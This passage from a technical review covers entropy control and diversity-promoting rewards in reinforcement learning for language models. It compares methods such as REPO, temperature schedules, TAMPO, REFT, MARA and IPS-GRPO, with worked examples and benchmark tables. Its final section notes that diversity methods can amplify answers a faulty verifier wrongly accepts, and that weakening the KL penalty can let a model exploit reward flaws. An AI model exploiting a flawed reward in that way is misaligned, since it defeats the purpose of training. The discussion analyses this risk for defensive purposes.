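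The equivalence holds for a version called REPO-D, which chooses $\beta$ at each position to cancel the predicted loss of entropy. The main experiments used another version, REPO-R, which sets $\beta = \zeta|A|$ and replaces $L$ with the plain log-probability to save computation. At the maximum strength, $\zeta = 0.05$, REPO-R multiplies the advantage of a token with probability 0.01 by 1.23 in a correct response and by 0.77 in a wrong one. The advantage of a token with probability 0.9 changes by only 0.5%. REPO-R resembles STARE in this respect. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, it has no effect when the advantage is zero.

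A controller starts $\zeta$ at a small value. After each iteration, it doubles $\zeta$ if entropy is below its initial level and halves it if entropy is above that level. If $\zeta$ becomes small enough, its sign flips, and REPO starts pushing entropy down.

### What REPO achieved

Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 90 AppWorld tasks and tested them on 168 normal and 417 harder ones. Their comparison is stronger than most in this area because they ran each method with three random seeds and included a plain entropy bonus with the same kind of controller. The table shows average success rates. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens, and ADAPO adjusts the clipping ceiling.

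| Method | 8B, normal | 8B, harder | 32B, normal | 32B, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | 21% | 67% | 46% |
| GRPO + adaptive bonus | 48% | 26% | 71% | 49% |
| GRPO + REPO-R | 49% | 25% | 73% | 54% |
| DAPO | 51% | 28% | 73% | 52% |
| ADAPO | 53% | 30% | 78% | 58% |
| GSPO | 56% | 32% | 69% | 51% |
| RLOO | 53% | 32% | 77% | 61% |

REPO-R beat GRPO in every column, but its lead over the adaptive bonus is within the variation between seeds. This result is the best evidence that a plain bonus over the full vocabulary can work if a controller keeps the bonus's strength in range. It also suggests that REPO's main advantage is that it saves memory.

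The study's headline AppWorld scores, a record 79% and 71%, came from RLOO with float16 training, not from REPO. They are the best of three seeds, so they exceed the averages in the table.

The need for entropy control depends on the starting model. With Qwen2.5-32B, entropy collapsed quickly under RLOO but not under LOOP, a close relative of GRPO. LOOP averaged 75% on normal tasks, compared with 73% for ADAPO.

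REPO-R brought no clear benefit on competition mathematics, where Petrenko and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens. On AIME 2024, the 8B model scored 45% with both GRPO and REPO-R, and the 32B model scored 51% with GRPO and 49% with REPO-R. The researchers had no separate validation problems and chose checkpoints by their test scores, which inflates all the numbers. The best 32B checkpoints trained with GRPO had gained entropy, so REPO-R had no entropy collapse to prevent.

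REPO-R looked more useful when a model had to learn a second task. The sequential experiment trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and AppWorld in both orders, again with three seeds. In either order, the REPO-R models, like the DAPO models, began the second task with plenty of entropy and learned it much better than the GRPO models did.

When AppWorld came second, part of the gap could reflect GRPO's weakness on AppWorld, where it also scored lowest of the three methods when training started from the original model. The reverse order provides stronger evidence, because the three methods scored about the same on AIME when training started from the original model. A gap that appears only after training on AppWorld suggests that the first stage removed something useful for the second. Researchers could test whether this was entropy by restoring the collapsed GRPO model's entropy before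 the second task and seeing whether it catches up with the other two.

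## Does a higher sampling temperature preserve exploration during training?

A higher sampling temperature immediately makes training rollouts more varied, but the policy can learn to cancel the effect, and most of the reported gains are small. Temperature changes which responses the policy generates, and so which ones it can learn from. Unlike an entropy bonus, it adds no term to the objective.

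### Training temperature and evaluation temperature

Temperature during training affects what the model learns, because only sampled responses receive rewards, while at evaluation it affects only sampling from the finished model. The two temperatures can differ. Luo and colleagues, for example, trained at 1.0 and tested at 0.7.

Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to three possible next tokens. At temperature 1.5 these become about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04, and the entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.61 nats. If eight rollouts reach this point, the chance that at least one samples the rarest token rises from 8% to 27%. If that token leads to a correct solution, GRPO can then reinforce it.

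But the higher temperature also applies when the model is copying a number or finishing a word. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and a single wrong token has the remaining 0.01. At temperature 1.5, the right token's probability falls to 0.955, and the chance of getting 100 such tokens right in a row falls from 37% to 1%.

The damage can also grow abruptly. If 0.1% of the probability at temperature 1 is spread evenly over 150,000 nonsense tokens, their total share rises to 2.3% at temperature 1.2 and 35% at 1.5. Real distributions are less even, but the calculation helps explain why there is often a sharp limit on usable temperatures. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained satisfactorily only at temperatures below 1.4.

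### When the loss uses a different temperature

Training software usually generates rollouts with one program and computes the loss with another. If the first program samples at temperature 1.5 and the second computes probabilities at temperature 1, the data are off-policy even if both use the same model parameters.

With this mismatch, the effects of equal advantages no longer cancel. In the three-token example, the top token has a probability of 79% in the sampler but 90% in the loss. If every sample has an advantage of +1, the three logits change on average by −0.11, +0.08 and +0.03 times the learning rate, which moves the policy towards the sampler's flatter distribution. If every sample has an advantage of −1, the changes reverse and the policy becomes sharper.

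GRPO's advantages sum to zero across the rollouts in a group, but not necessarily across their tokens. Suppose two correct rollouts have 1,000 tokens each and an advantage of +1, while two wrong ones have 3,000 tokens each and an advantage of −1. If every token has equal weight, as in DAPO, the average advantage per token is −0.5. When wrong answers are longer, uncorrected sampling above temperature 1 can therefore lower entropy, even though its users intend to raise it.

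Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove the general rule, assuming small steps and a separate logit for every token at every position. They also tested it on a 2-billion-parameter model by changing how training treated responses that ran over the length limit. Counting these responses as failures made the average advantage per token negative, while leaving them out of the loss made it positive. When the sampler was sharper than the policy, counting them as failures raised entropy and leaving them out lowered it. At temperature 1.2 the difference reversed, as the theory predicts. When the sampler matched the policy, the two treatments gave indistinguishable results.

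The simplest correction is to divide the logits by the sampling temperature in the loss as well. Zhuang and colleagues compared training with and without this correction, using a scheme that varied the temperature from token to token. Training with the correction was more stable, especially early in training, and performed better.

Another correction is to weight each token by its probability in the loss divided by its probability in the sampler. For the three tokens, these ratios are 1.14, 0.53 and 0.25. Sampling the second token 17% of the time and weighting it by 0.53 gives 0.09, its original probability. On average, the correction therefore removes the extra emphasis on rare tokens, although the policy still samples them more often. Clipping interferes with this, because ratios of 0.53 and 0.25 are already below GRPO's usual floor of 0.8, so rare tokens in wrong responses get no gradient.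 If the sampling program records probabilities from before it applied the temperature, every ratio starts at 1 and the correction has no effect.

*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed clipping range with a limit that depends on how uneven the ratios are. The method caps each token's weight at the effective sample size, which is the square of the average ratio divided by the average squared ratio. This value is 1 when all the ratios are equal and about 0.93 in the three-token example. As it falls, the method penalises divergence from the sampler more strongly. The method succeeded most clearly with rollouts generated at low numerical precision, where plain GRPO ended up worse than the untrained model.

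### Can the policy cancel out a higher temperature?

If training multiplies every logit by 1.5, sampling at temperature 1.5 gives the original probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, but sampling at temperature 1 gives 0.97, 0.03 and 0.001. A policy that has fully offset its training temperature is therefore narrower than before when evaluated at temperature 1.

Rewards push the policy toward sharper logits because these remove many of the extra mistakes caused by a higher sampling temperature, but the higher temperature also slows this sharpening. When sampling and the loss both use a temperature of 1.5, ordinary gradient ascent changes the sampled distribution's effective logits $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times more slowly than at temperature 1, given the same advantages. AdamW would probably remove part of this delay because it rescales its steps.

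A higher fixed temperature may only delay entropy collapse, but the evidence is indirect. Luo and colleagues argue that collapse reinforces itself, because a sharper policy samples fewer of the rare tokens that could raise its entropy again. But they sampled at temperature 1.0 and did not test a higher setting. A direct test would train models at several fixed temperatures for thousands of steps and measure each model's entropy at temperature 1.0.

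Better evidence that policies offset the temperature comes from a method that keeps adjusting it. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use this rule to hold entropy at its level in the first batch:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t\left(1 + \frac{\tau_t \ln(H_{\text{init}}/H_t)}{\ln|V| + \ln\ln|V|}\right)$$

Here $H_{\text{init}}$ is the initial entropy, $H_t$ the current entropy and $|V|$ the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a temperature of 1, a 10% fall in entropy raises the temperature by 0.7%, and a 50% fall raises it by 4.8%. The changes are small because the derivation assumes one dominant token and very many equally unlikely ones, whose combined probability grows quickly with temperature. Restoring entropy this way would mostly add nonsense tokens, so the formula works better as a rule for adjusting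 temperature than as a description of useful exploration.

The rule kept entropy roughly constant, but the temperature had to keep rising during training, as one would expect if the logits were becoming sharper.

Liao and colleagues ran each setup three times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged the scores on four mathematics benchmarks. The scheduler raised pass@16 from 79.8% to 81.8% but barely changed pass@1, from 51.2% to 51.4%. An entropy bonus lowered pass@16 to 78.4% and pass@1 to 49.7%. When they gradually reduced the entropy target by 10% over the last two-fifths of training, pass@1 rose to 51.9% and pass@16 fell back to 80.7%.

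Simpler schedules raise the temperature without measuring entropy. Zhuang and colleagues found that adding 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a linear rise, while adding 0.05 every 25 steps did worse. They suggest the more frequent increases left the model too little time to adjust. But both stepped schedules rise at the same average rate, and the smaller steps are closer to a linear rise, so chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

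### Several temperatures at once

Another way to avoid choosing one temperature is to use several within each group of rollouts. Zhuang and colleagues found that a model trained with a mixture of temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4 at first learned about as quickly as one trained at the fastest single temperature, and overtook it by step 95. Mixing 1.0 with four temperatures between 1.8 and 2.1 matched training at 1.0 alone, with an accuracy of about 56%. When those four temperatures were raised to between 2.8 and 3.1, the model still reached 51%.

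This makes a mixture of temperatures a good safeguard against a badly chosen one, but it doesn't show that the highest-temperature rollouts were useful. Most of them probably failed, which would have lowered the group's average reward and so increased the advantages of correct rollouts at temperature 1. The policy could therefore have kept learning mainly from responses it already favoured.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried raising the temperature only at uncertain tokens. Their sampler records recent token entropies and uses the higher temperature when the next token's entropy is among the highest of these. It should therefore sample most copied numbers and word endings at the lower temperature.

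On AIME 2024, training at a higher sampling temperature raised average accuracy to 23.5%, from 18.0% with DAPO at temperature 1. On AIME 2025, average accuracy rose from 9.9% to 11.5%, but pass@256 fell from 51.7% to 40.5%, a loss of three or four problems out of 30. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the fall to the model spreading its probability over more solution paths. This explanation is doubtful because a wider spread should normally help when there are 256 attempts. A simpler reading is that the higher temperature produced a model that was more accurate but solved fewer different problems.

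### Learning the temperature from rewards

Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, let the rewards choose the temperature. Their method, TAMPO, keeps a probability for each of ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5, and each training step works as follows:

1. The method draws one temperature, samples eight rollouts for each of 32 problems, and updates the model with GRPO as usual.
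2. It calculates how likely each rollout would have been at each of the ten temperatures. This uses the existing rollouts, so it needs no new ones.
3. It converts those likelihoods into ten weights that add up to 1, then multiplies them by the rollout's advantage. A correct rollout adds credit to the temperatures that make it most likely, and a wrong one subtracts credit.
4. It averages the credit over the batch and mixes the result into a running average, with a weight of 5%.
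5. It rescales the running averages so that the worst temperature has a probability of zero and all ten add up to 1.

For example, suppose a correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and weights of 0.7 for temperature 1.2 and 0.3 for temperature 1.1. The rollout adds 1.73 × 0.7 = 1.21 to the credit for 1.2 and 1.73 × 0.3 = 0.52 to the credit for 1.1. For the first tenth of training, the method samples at temperature 1.0 while it collects this information.

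Dang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in this way and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks, always testing at temperature 1:

| Training temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| 0.9 | 42.0% | 60.8% |
| 1.2 | 41.6% | 61.1% |
| 1.5 | 42.6% | 62.1% |
| Rising from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8% | 59.7% |
| TAMPO | 44.5% | 63.8% |

The fixed temperatures differ by only one point in pass@1, so the choice among them hardly mattered here. TAMPO beats the best of them by 1.9 points, but that lead is uncertain. The AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests that each problem was scored on a single attempt. One more correct answer on either test would raise the average by at least half a point. TAMPO's own settings mattered more than the choice of fixed temperature, since other running-average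 weights and ways of drawing the temperature gave between 40.9% and 43.6%.

Training lasted 200 steps, which is too short to show whether TAMPO prevents a collapse or postpones it.

The method's credit assignment is also puzzling. Dang and colleagues found that responses sampled at a temperature of 1.5 were usually most likely at much lower temperatures, and responses sampled at 0.9 at higher ones. In theory, a response of thousands of tokens should be most likely at very nearly the temperature that produced it. They conclude that moderate temperatures are better for finding good responses. A mismatch between the sampling and scoring programs might also explain part of the pattern.

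Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, used TAMPO as a baseline for their own method, IntroLLM. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, TAMPO averaged 28.3%, compared with 29.4% for a fixed temperature of 1.2. On a 4-billion-parameter model, TAMPO averaged 38.8% and the fixed temperature 39.6%. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, but these results give little reason to expect TAMPO to beat a well-chosen fixed temperature.

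IntroLLM sets the temperature separately for each token. A small added network takes the model's internal state as input and determines whether to change the temperature. If so, it draws a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. Training alternates between this network and the language model, with the same rewards for both, and the loss uses the same temperatures as the rollout. The network learned to set higher temperatures on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider".

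IntroLLM averaged 30.5% on the smaller model and 40.9% on the larger one, about one point above the best alternative in each case. Its pass@8 on the larger model was 73.5%, compared with 69.2% for TAMPO. But Zhou and colleagues tested each method with its own temperature strategy, so IntroLLM also adjusted the temperature during evaluation. Its higher scores could therefore come from what the model learned in training, from how it was sampled during evaluation, or from both.

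The adaptive methods also moved temperature in different directions during training. TAMPO started at about 1.3 and lowered it, the scheduler from Liao and colleagues kept raising it, and IntroLLM's average temperature rose, fell and rose again. If timing were the main source of the gains, one would expect these schedules to be more similar.

### Exploring at the first token

Some alternatives are so improbable that they are rarely sampled at any reasonable temperature. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) studies the first token of a response, usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most probable first token an average probability of 65%, and its twentieth-ranked token about one in 77,000. When forced to start with the twentieth-ranked token, the model still solved 85.4% of problems, compared with 87.7%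 for the most probable one. Even at temperature 2, the twentieth-ranked token would appear in only about 1.4% of groups of eight rollouts.

REFT takes the 20 most likely first tokens, picks four at random with equal probability, and divides the rollouts evenly among them. It samples the rest of each response at the normal temperature. REFT doesn't correct the loss for this change, because a correction would restore the original bias toward the most likely opening.

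Kim and No compared it with temperature-based methods by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.5% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
| Several temperatures per group | 85.1% | 95.5% | 98.3% |
| Higher temperature at uncertain tokens | 85.7% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
| Temperature 2 at the first token only | 85.6% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| REFT | 86.3% | 96.1% | 99.4% |

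The temperature methods improved pass@1 and pass@8 slightly but didn't improve pass@64. REFT improved all three, though its pass@64 gain was only about ten problems out of 1,319. REFT made a larger difference on harder mathematics. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average pass@1 on four competition-level benchmarks rose from 37.6% under GRPO to 43.8% under REFT, and pass@64 rose from 69.0% to 71.5%.

REFT kept most of its advantage in pass@1 when Kim and No excluded the first token from the loss, which suggests that the model benefited from the unfamiliar continuations. GRPO's results barely changed with the same exclusion. Forcing the same choice at the most uncertain of the first 64 tokens helped less, perhaps because it interrupted reasoning that had already begun.

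REFT works because it targets a place where unlikely choices are known to be nearly as good as likely ones. Raising the temperature uses no such information. It can make rare tokens be sampled more often if the model already gives them some probability, but it raises the probability of a token that begins a promising new method and a token that is a careless mistake equally if their logits are the same.

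## Can the reward be changed so that the best policy is a varied one?

When a verifier accepts several answers, a small change to the reward can make the highest-scoring policy one that gives all of them equally often. Such changes have greatly increased variety on tasks with short answers. The evidence from mathematics is weaker, partly because most experiments there measured accuracy rather than the number of distinct solutions. Several of these changes also make a policy more vulnerable to the verifier's mistakes.

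### Making every good response equally likely

Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives a response $y$ a weight of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. MARA takes the good response that the reference model finds most probable and uses it as an anchor, $z$. Another good response will be as likely as the anchor if its corrected reward $\bar R(y)$ gives it the same weight:

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \frac{\bar R(y)}{\beta} = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) + \frac{R(z)}{\beta}$$

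Solving for the corrected reward gives

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

MARA applies this correction to every response that scores above a chosen threshold and leaves the other rewards unchanged. In the earlier example, the reference model answers 3 with probability 0.60 and −3 with probability 0.06, so 3 is the anchor. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus for −3 is $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$, and the optimal policy gives each answer a probability of 0.50.

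Subtracting the KL penalty from the corrected reward during training cancels the reference probability of $y$ and leaves a good response with $R(z) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \beta\log\pi(y)$. The last term is an entropy bonus that applies only to good responses, so unlike a plain entropy bonus, it never rewards the policy for spreading probability over wrong answers.

However, MARA equalises the probabilities of whole responses, not answers. If a model can write −3 in ten ways and 3 in only one, the best policy answers −3 ten times as often. The problem is worse for long responses, because small differences in log-probability per token add up. Suppose two correct responses have 500 tokens each, with average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.4 per token under the reference model. They differ by 100 nats, so at $\beta = 0.01$ the less likely one receives a bonus of 1, as much as the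 reward for being correct. It may be less likely because it uses an unusual method, or only because it is awkwardly phrased.

GX-Chen and colleagues had their clearest success with MARA on the task of picking 1 or 2 at random, where nearly all ordinary runs collapsed onto one answer. Many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often and still used the required format. The researchers didn't test MARA on long mathematical solutions.

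They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests, using a reward model instead of a verifier, and counted the distinct ideas in ten replies to each test prompt. RLOO, the algorithm they modified, averaged 3.88 ideas. MARA averaged 4.14 with the usual reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the second gain is reasonably convincing. Test rewards also rose, from 1.28 to 1.45 and 1.60 respectively, but the distance between the replies' embeddings did not.

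In a third experiment, a chemical language model generated molecules as strings of text, and a simulator scored each one as a potential drug. With a budget of 10,000 evaluations, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for the established method REINVENT. A different setting raised REINVENT's count to 6,746, which is within the variation between seeds. MARA's molecules were no more varied in their broad structure than REINVENT's.

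### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

IPS-GRPO, the method Sinha and colleagues propose, works with answers instead of whole responses. For each rollout, it counts the share $\hat p$ of the group that gave the same answer, and divides the reward by that share. A floor $\epsilon$ on the share limits how large the result can get:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{\max(\hat p,\ \epsilon)}$$

GRPO then computes advantages from the scaled rewards as usual. Suppose five of eight rollouts give correct answer A, one gives correct answer B, and two are wrong. A has a share of 5/8, so each A rollout gets a scaled reward of 1.6. B has a share of 1/8, so its rollout gets 8, and the wrong rollouts get 0. The mean is 2, so the common correct answer is below average and the update lowers its probability.

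| Method | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| IPS-GRPO | −0.17 | +2.54 | −0.85 |
| IPS-GRPO with a floor of 0.2 | −0.02 | +2.34 | −1.13 |

Without the floor, the mean scaled reward always equals the number of distinct correct answers in the group. An answer loses probability once its share exceeds one half if there are two correct answers, or a quarter if there are four. This is the right behaviour if the aim is to give every correct answer equally often.

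Spreading probability across correct answers is less welcome when people will see only one reply and don't care which correct answer they get, because accuracy can fall for a while. Suppose two correct answers, A and B, have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, and a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.05. Under the learning equation that Sinha and colleagues derive, A's logit falls at a rate of 0.8 and the wrong answer's at only 0.1. B gains most of the probability that A loses, but the wrong answer also gains some. Errors eventually disappear, since the equation's stable solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward, but a run that stops early could leave the policy less accurate than before.

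When only one answer is correct, the scaling has no effect, because all the correct rollouts have the same scaled reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the shared factor. On an ordinary competition problem, IPS-GRPO is therefore identical to GRPO, unless someone defines the "answer" as the strategy used to solve the problem.

The main test was HypoSpace, a benchmark on which researchers can list every valid answer. A model has to propose causal graphs that fit some observations, block structures that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit a partial truth table. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with five random seeds and measured the share of valid answers that its samples covered:

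| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains in variety of any method here, and the benchmark counts distinct valid answers directly. The tasks are tiny, though, and coverage doesn't show how many samples were invalid. Coverage on the causal graphs also varied widely with the group size and the floor, from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the headline figure comes from the best combination. With a floor of 0.2, coverage was 25.6% for groups of 32 but above 40% for groups of 16 or 64. This dip suggests that the results are noisier than the small reported errors imply.

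With IPS-GRPO, the policy also kept reaching both goals in the grid world where 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to the other. But it settled on a few paths to each, because the scaling preserves variety only between answers that are defined as different, and paths to the same goal counted as the same answer.

The molecule results are harder to interpret. On the first of two tasks, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 high-scoring molecules and REINVENT found 5,695. On the second, where a molecule must be made entirely by one family of reactions, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. GX-Chen and colleagues had found 5,433 with REINVENT on their version of the second task. They used a different target protein, a different reward formula and twice the budget, but finding only one molecule still raises doubts about how well the REINVENT baseline was set up. Sinha and colleagues also replaced REINVENT's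 learning algorithm with GRPO and did not test GRPO without the scaling. If every molecule in a group is different, all the shares are equal and the scaling does nothing, so some of the gain may come from the change of algorithm.

### A bonus for unlikely proofs

In theorem proving, the verifier is almost never wrong. The programming language Lean checks every step of a proof, and any valid proof will do. People can therefore sample hundreds of attempts and keep one that passes, which makes pass@k more important than pass@1.

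He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a 7-billion-parameter prover with GRPO. The trained model solved clearly more theorems than before with up to about 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer with 512. GRPO had almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs. This matters for pass@512, the probability of proving a theorem at least once in 512 attempts. If a model proves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, making correct proofs 20% more likely raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%, but the same increase adds almost nothing if the model already succeeds once in eight attempts.

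Their remedy is the unlikeliness reward. It ranks the $G$ rollouts in a group by their probability under the current policy, with 1 for the most probable, and reduces the reward of probable correct proofs:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \mathrm{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

Wrong proofs still get 0. In the group of eight above, suppose the five A rollouts are the most probable and B is the least probable. The A rollouts then have advantages from +0.34 to +0.67, and B has +0.91. This correction is much smaller than IPS-GRPO's, and every correct rollout here still has a positive advantage.

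He and colleagues write that the verifier's reward still determines the direction of each update, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the wrong one is the least probable, the mean reward is 0.848, and the 12 most probable correct proofs receive rewards below that mean. Their training does skip groups in which every proof is correct.

They counted how many of 9,600 training theorems each version solved in a single pass through the data, with 32 attempts per theorem:

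| Training | Updates per batch | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO, stronger KL penalty | 2 | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger KL penalty | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger KL penalty | 2 | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness reward improved pass@k at large $k$ on held-out theorems but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. Making a second update per batch, without the reward, improved results nearly as much. He et al. suggest that the first update moves probable proofs past the clipping limit, so the second acts mostly on improbable ones. The unlikeliness reward takes less time per step, since a second update made each training step about 37% longer in their timings. A stronger KL penalty alone stopped the decline in pass@k but brought little improvement over the original model.

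In a larger run, the model trained with the full recipe proved 88.8% of held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 87.5% for an existing prover trained with GRPO. On the standard miniF2F test, it scored 50.6% and the existing prover scored 51.2%. These differences are too small to show which is better.

Ranking by probability has the same weakness as MARA, because a long-winded version of a common proof is also improbable. Even so, the number of different proofs generated during training fell at first and then recovered with ranking, whereas it kept falling with the other methods.

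### Matching a distribution of rewards

Some researchers argue that the policy should match a whole distribution in which better responses are more likely, instead of maximising the average reward. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, use a target proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{15\hat A}$, where $\hat A$ is the reward standardised within the group, as in GRPO. A small extra network estimates the constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training then minimises

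$$\Big(\log Z + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 15\,\hat A\Big)^2$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The division by length keeps the gradients of long responses from exploding.

Apart from the standardised rewards and the division by length, this target is the optimum of ordinary reward maximisation with a KL penalty of 1/15, so 3 would still be ten times as likely as −3. Because of the division by length, the target also requires a gap of at least 30 nats per token between right and wrong rollouts in the same group, since their standardised rewards differ by at least 2. A policy can't come close to that, so in practice the loss keeps raising the probability of correct responses and lowering that of wrong ones, much as GRPO does.

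FlowRL nevertheless did well in its original tests. With Qwen2.5-32B, it averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. GPT-4o-mini rated its solutions nearly twice as diverse as PPO's. However, the GRPO baseline looks weak, because its score on one benchmark fell from 27.0% to 19.0% during training.

Other groups have not reproduced FlowRL's advantage. FlowRL covered fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both methods and measured average accuracies of 40.2% for FlowRL and 42.5% for GRPO.

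DMPO adds a matching term to GRPO's loss. Each rollout's target share of the group is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near 1. In the group of eight, the target share is 0.148 for each correct rollout and 0.055 for each wrong one. The policy's own shares come from a softmax over the rollouts' average log-probabilities per token, and the term penalises the squared difference between the two sets of shares. Since A and B rollouts have the same target, the term raises the probability of whichever has the less probable tokens. Unlike FlowRL's target, DMPO's does not use the reference model's probabilities.

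Li and colleagues tested DMPO on ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. These problems have many valid solutions but few good ones, so the team scored each solution against the result of a standard algorithm. DMPO averaged 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. When the problems were presented as images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. On mathematics, DMPO averaged 44.5%, two points above GRPO.

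These results show better solutions, as one would expect from a policy that keeps exploring, but Li and colleagues didn't count distinct solutions, and DMPO's token entropy was lower than GRPO's. When they replaced the squared difference with a Jensen–Shannon divergence, the score was 38.6%, almost the same as GRPO's. If matching the distribution were the main source of the gain, a different measure of the mismatch should have kept more of it.

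### Rehearsing the original model's answers

DPH-RL, the method in *The Choice of Divergence*, changes the penalty but not the reward. It uses divergences such as the forward KL, which it can estimate from responses sampled from the initial model before training. Minimising the forward KL amounts to training the policy to reproduce those responses by supervised learning.

The forward KL penalty restores answers that have become rare faster than the reverse KL penalty does. Suppose training has reduced the probability of −3 from 0.06 to 0.001, and the policy otherwise answers 3. The forward KL then pushes the logit of −3 back up about 13 times as strongly as the reverse KL does, because 6% of the stored responses are −3. But 34% of the stored responses are wrong, and unless developers remove them, the policy is trained on those too.

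In experiments on mathematics and writing SQL queries, DPH-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k and kept the model from forgetting skills outside its training tasks. It also needs no reference model in memory during training. *SAGE* (2026), however, warns that weakening the usual penalty, including by switching to forward KL, often destabilises training and can lower pass@1.

### What must each method know?

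| Method | Information needed besides the reward | What it aims for among correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | Reference probabilities and a threshold for a good response | Equal probability for every response |
| IPS-GRPO | Which rollouts gave the same answer | Equal probability for every answer |
| Unlikeliness reward | The order of the rollouts' current probabilities | More weight on improbable responses |
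| FlowRL | Reference probabilities | The reference model's proportions |
| DMPO | The rollouts' current probabilities | Equal log-probability per token |
| DPH-RL | Stored responses from the initial model | Roughly the initial proportions |

Training already computes most of the probabilities, but they don't show whether two responses express the same idea. Recognising identical answers takes more care, because if a program treated 1/2 and 0.5 as different, IPS-GRPO would reward a policy for writing one number in several ways. The HypoSpace experiments avoided this by converting equivalent graphs and formulas to a common form.

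None of the six methods can distinguish between strategies. IPS-GRPO could balance them if another model sorted the rollouts into groups, as DARLING does for open-ended writing, but the policy might then learn to make one strategy look like several. Pass@k training avoids the problem by rewarding a set of attempts if any of them is correct.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

The reference model's preferences limit variety, but they also protect against errors in the verifier. Suppose a bug makes the verifier accept 81 as a number whose square is 9, and the reference model gives 81 a probability of 0.0001. Under an ordinary KL penalty, the best policy answers 81 about 0.015% of the time, because 81 stays as rare relative to 3 as it was in the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, MARA adds 0.87 to the reward for 81, as it would for a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives. The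 best policy then gives 3, −3 and the wrong answer 81 a third of the time each. IPS-GRPO has the same optimum.

A policy has to sample 81 before it can learn to repeat it. At this probability, 81 appears in about one of every 600 groups of 16. If it appears once and the other 15 rollouts answer 3, GRPO gives every rollout zero advantage, so the policy learns nothing from the group. IPS-GRPO gives 81 a large advantage, +3.87, and each 3 an advantage of −0.26. The floor on the shares doesn't change these advantages, because the group has only two different rewards and standardising them gives the same result whatever the gap between them.

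The damage grows with the number of wrong answers the verifier accepts. If it accepts one correct answer and nine wrong ones, a policy that produces all ten equally often is right only 10% of the time. In mathematics, a verifier that checks only the final number also accepts solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning, and a method that spread probability evenly across strategies would treat each new fallacy as another strategy to preserve.

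Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that preserving variety can also keep undesirable outputs if the reward fails to penalise them. *SAGE* keeps the penalty, because removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward, and reshapes the reference distribution where the model is uncertain. The unlikeliness reward carries less risk, because a rare response can receive at most about a third more reward than a common one, and He and colleagues used it with Lean, a reliable proof verifier. With a less reliable verifier, developers could check a sample of the rarest accepted answers before giving them extra weight.

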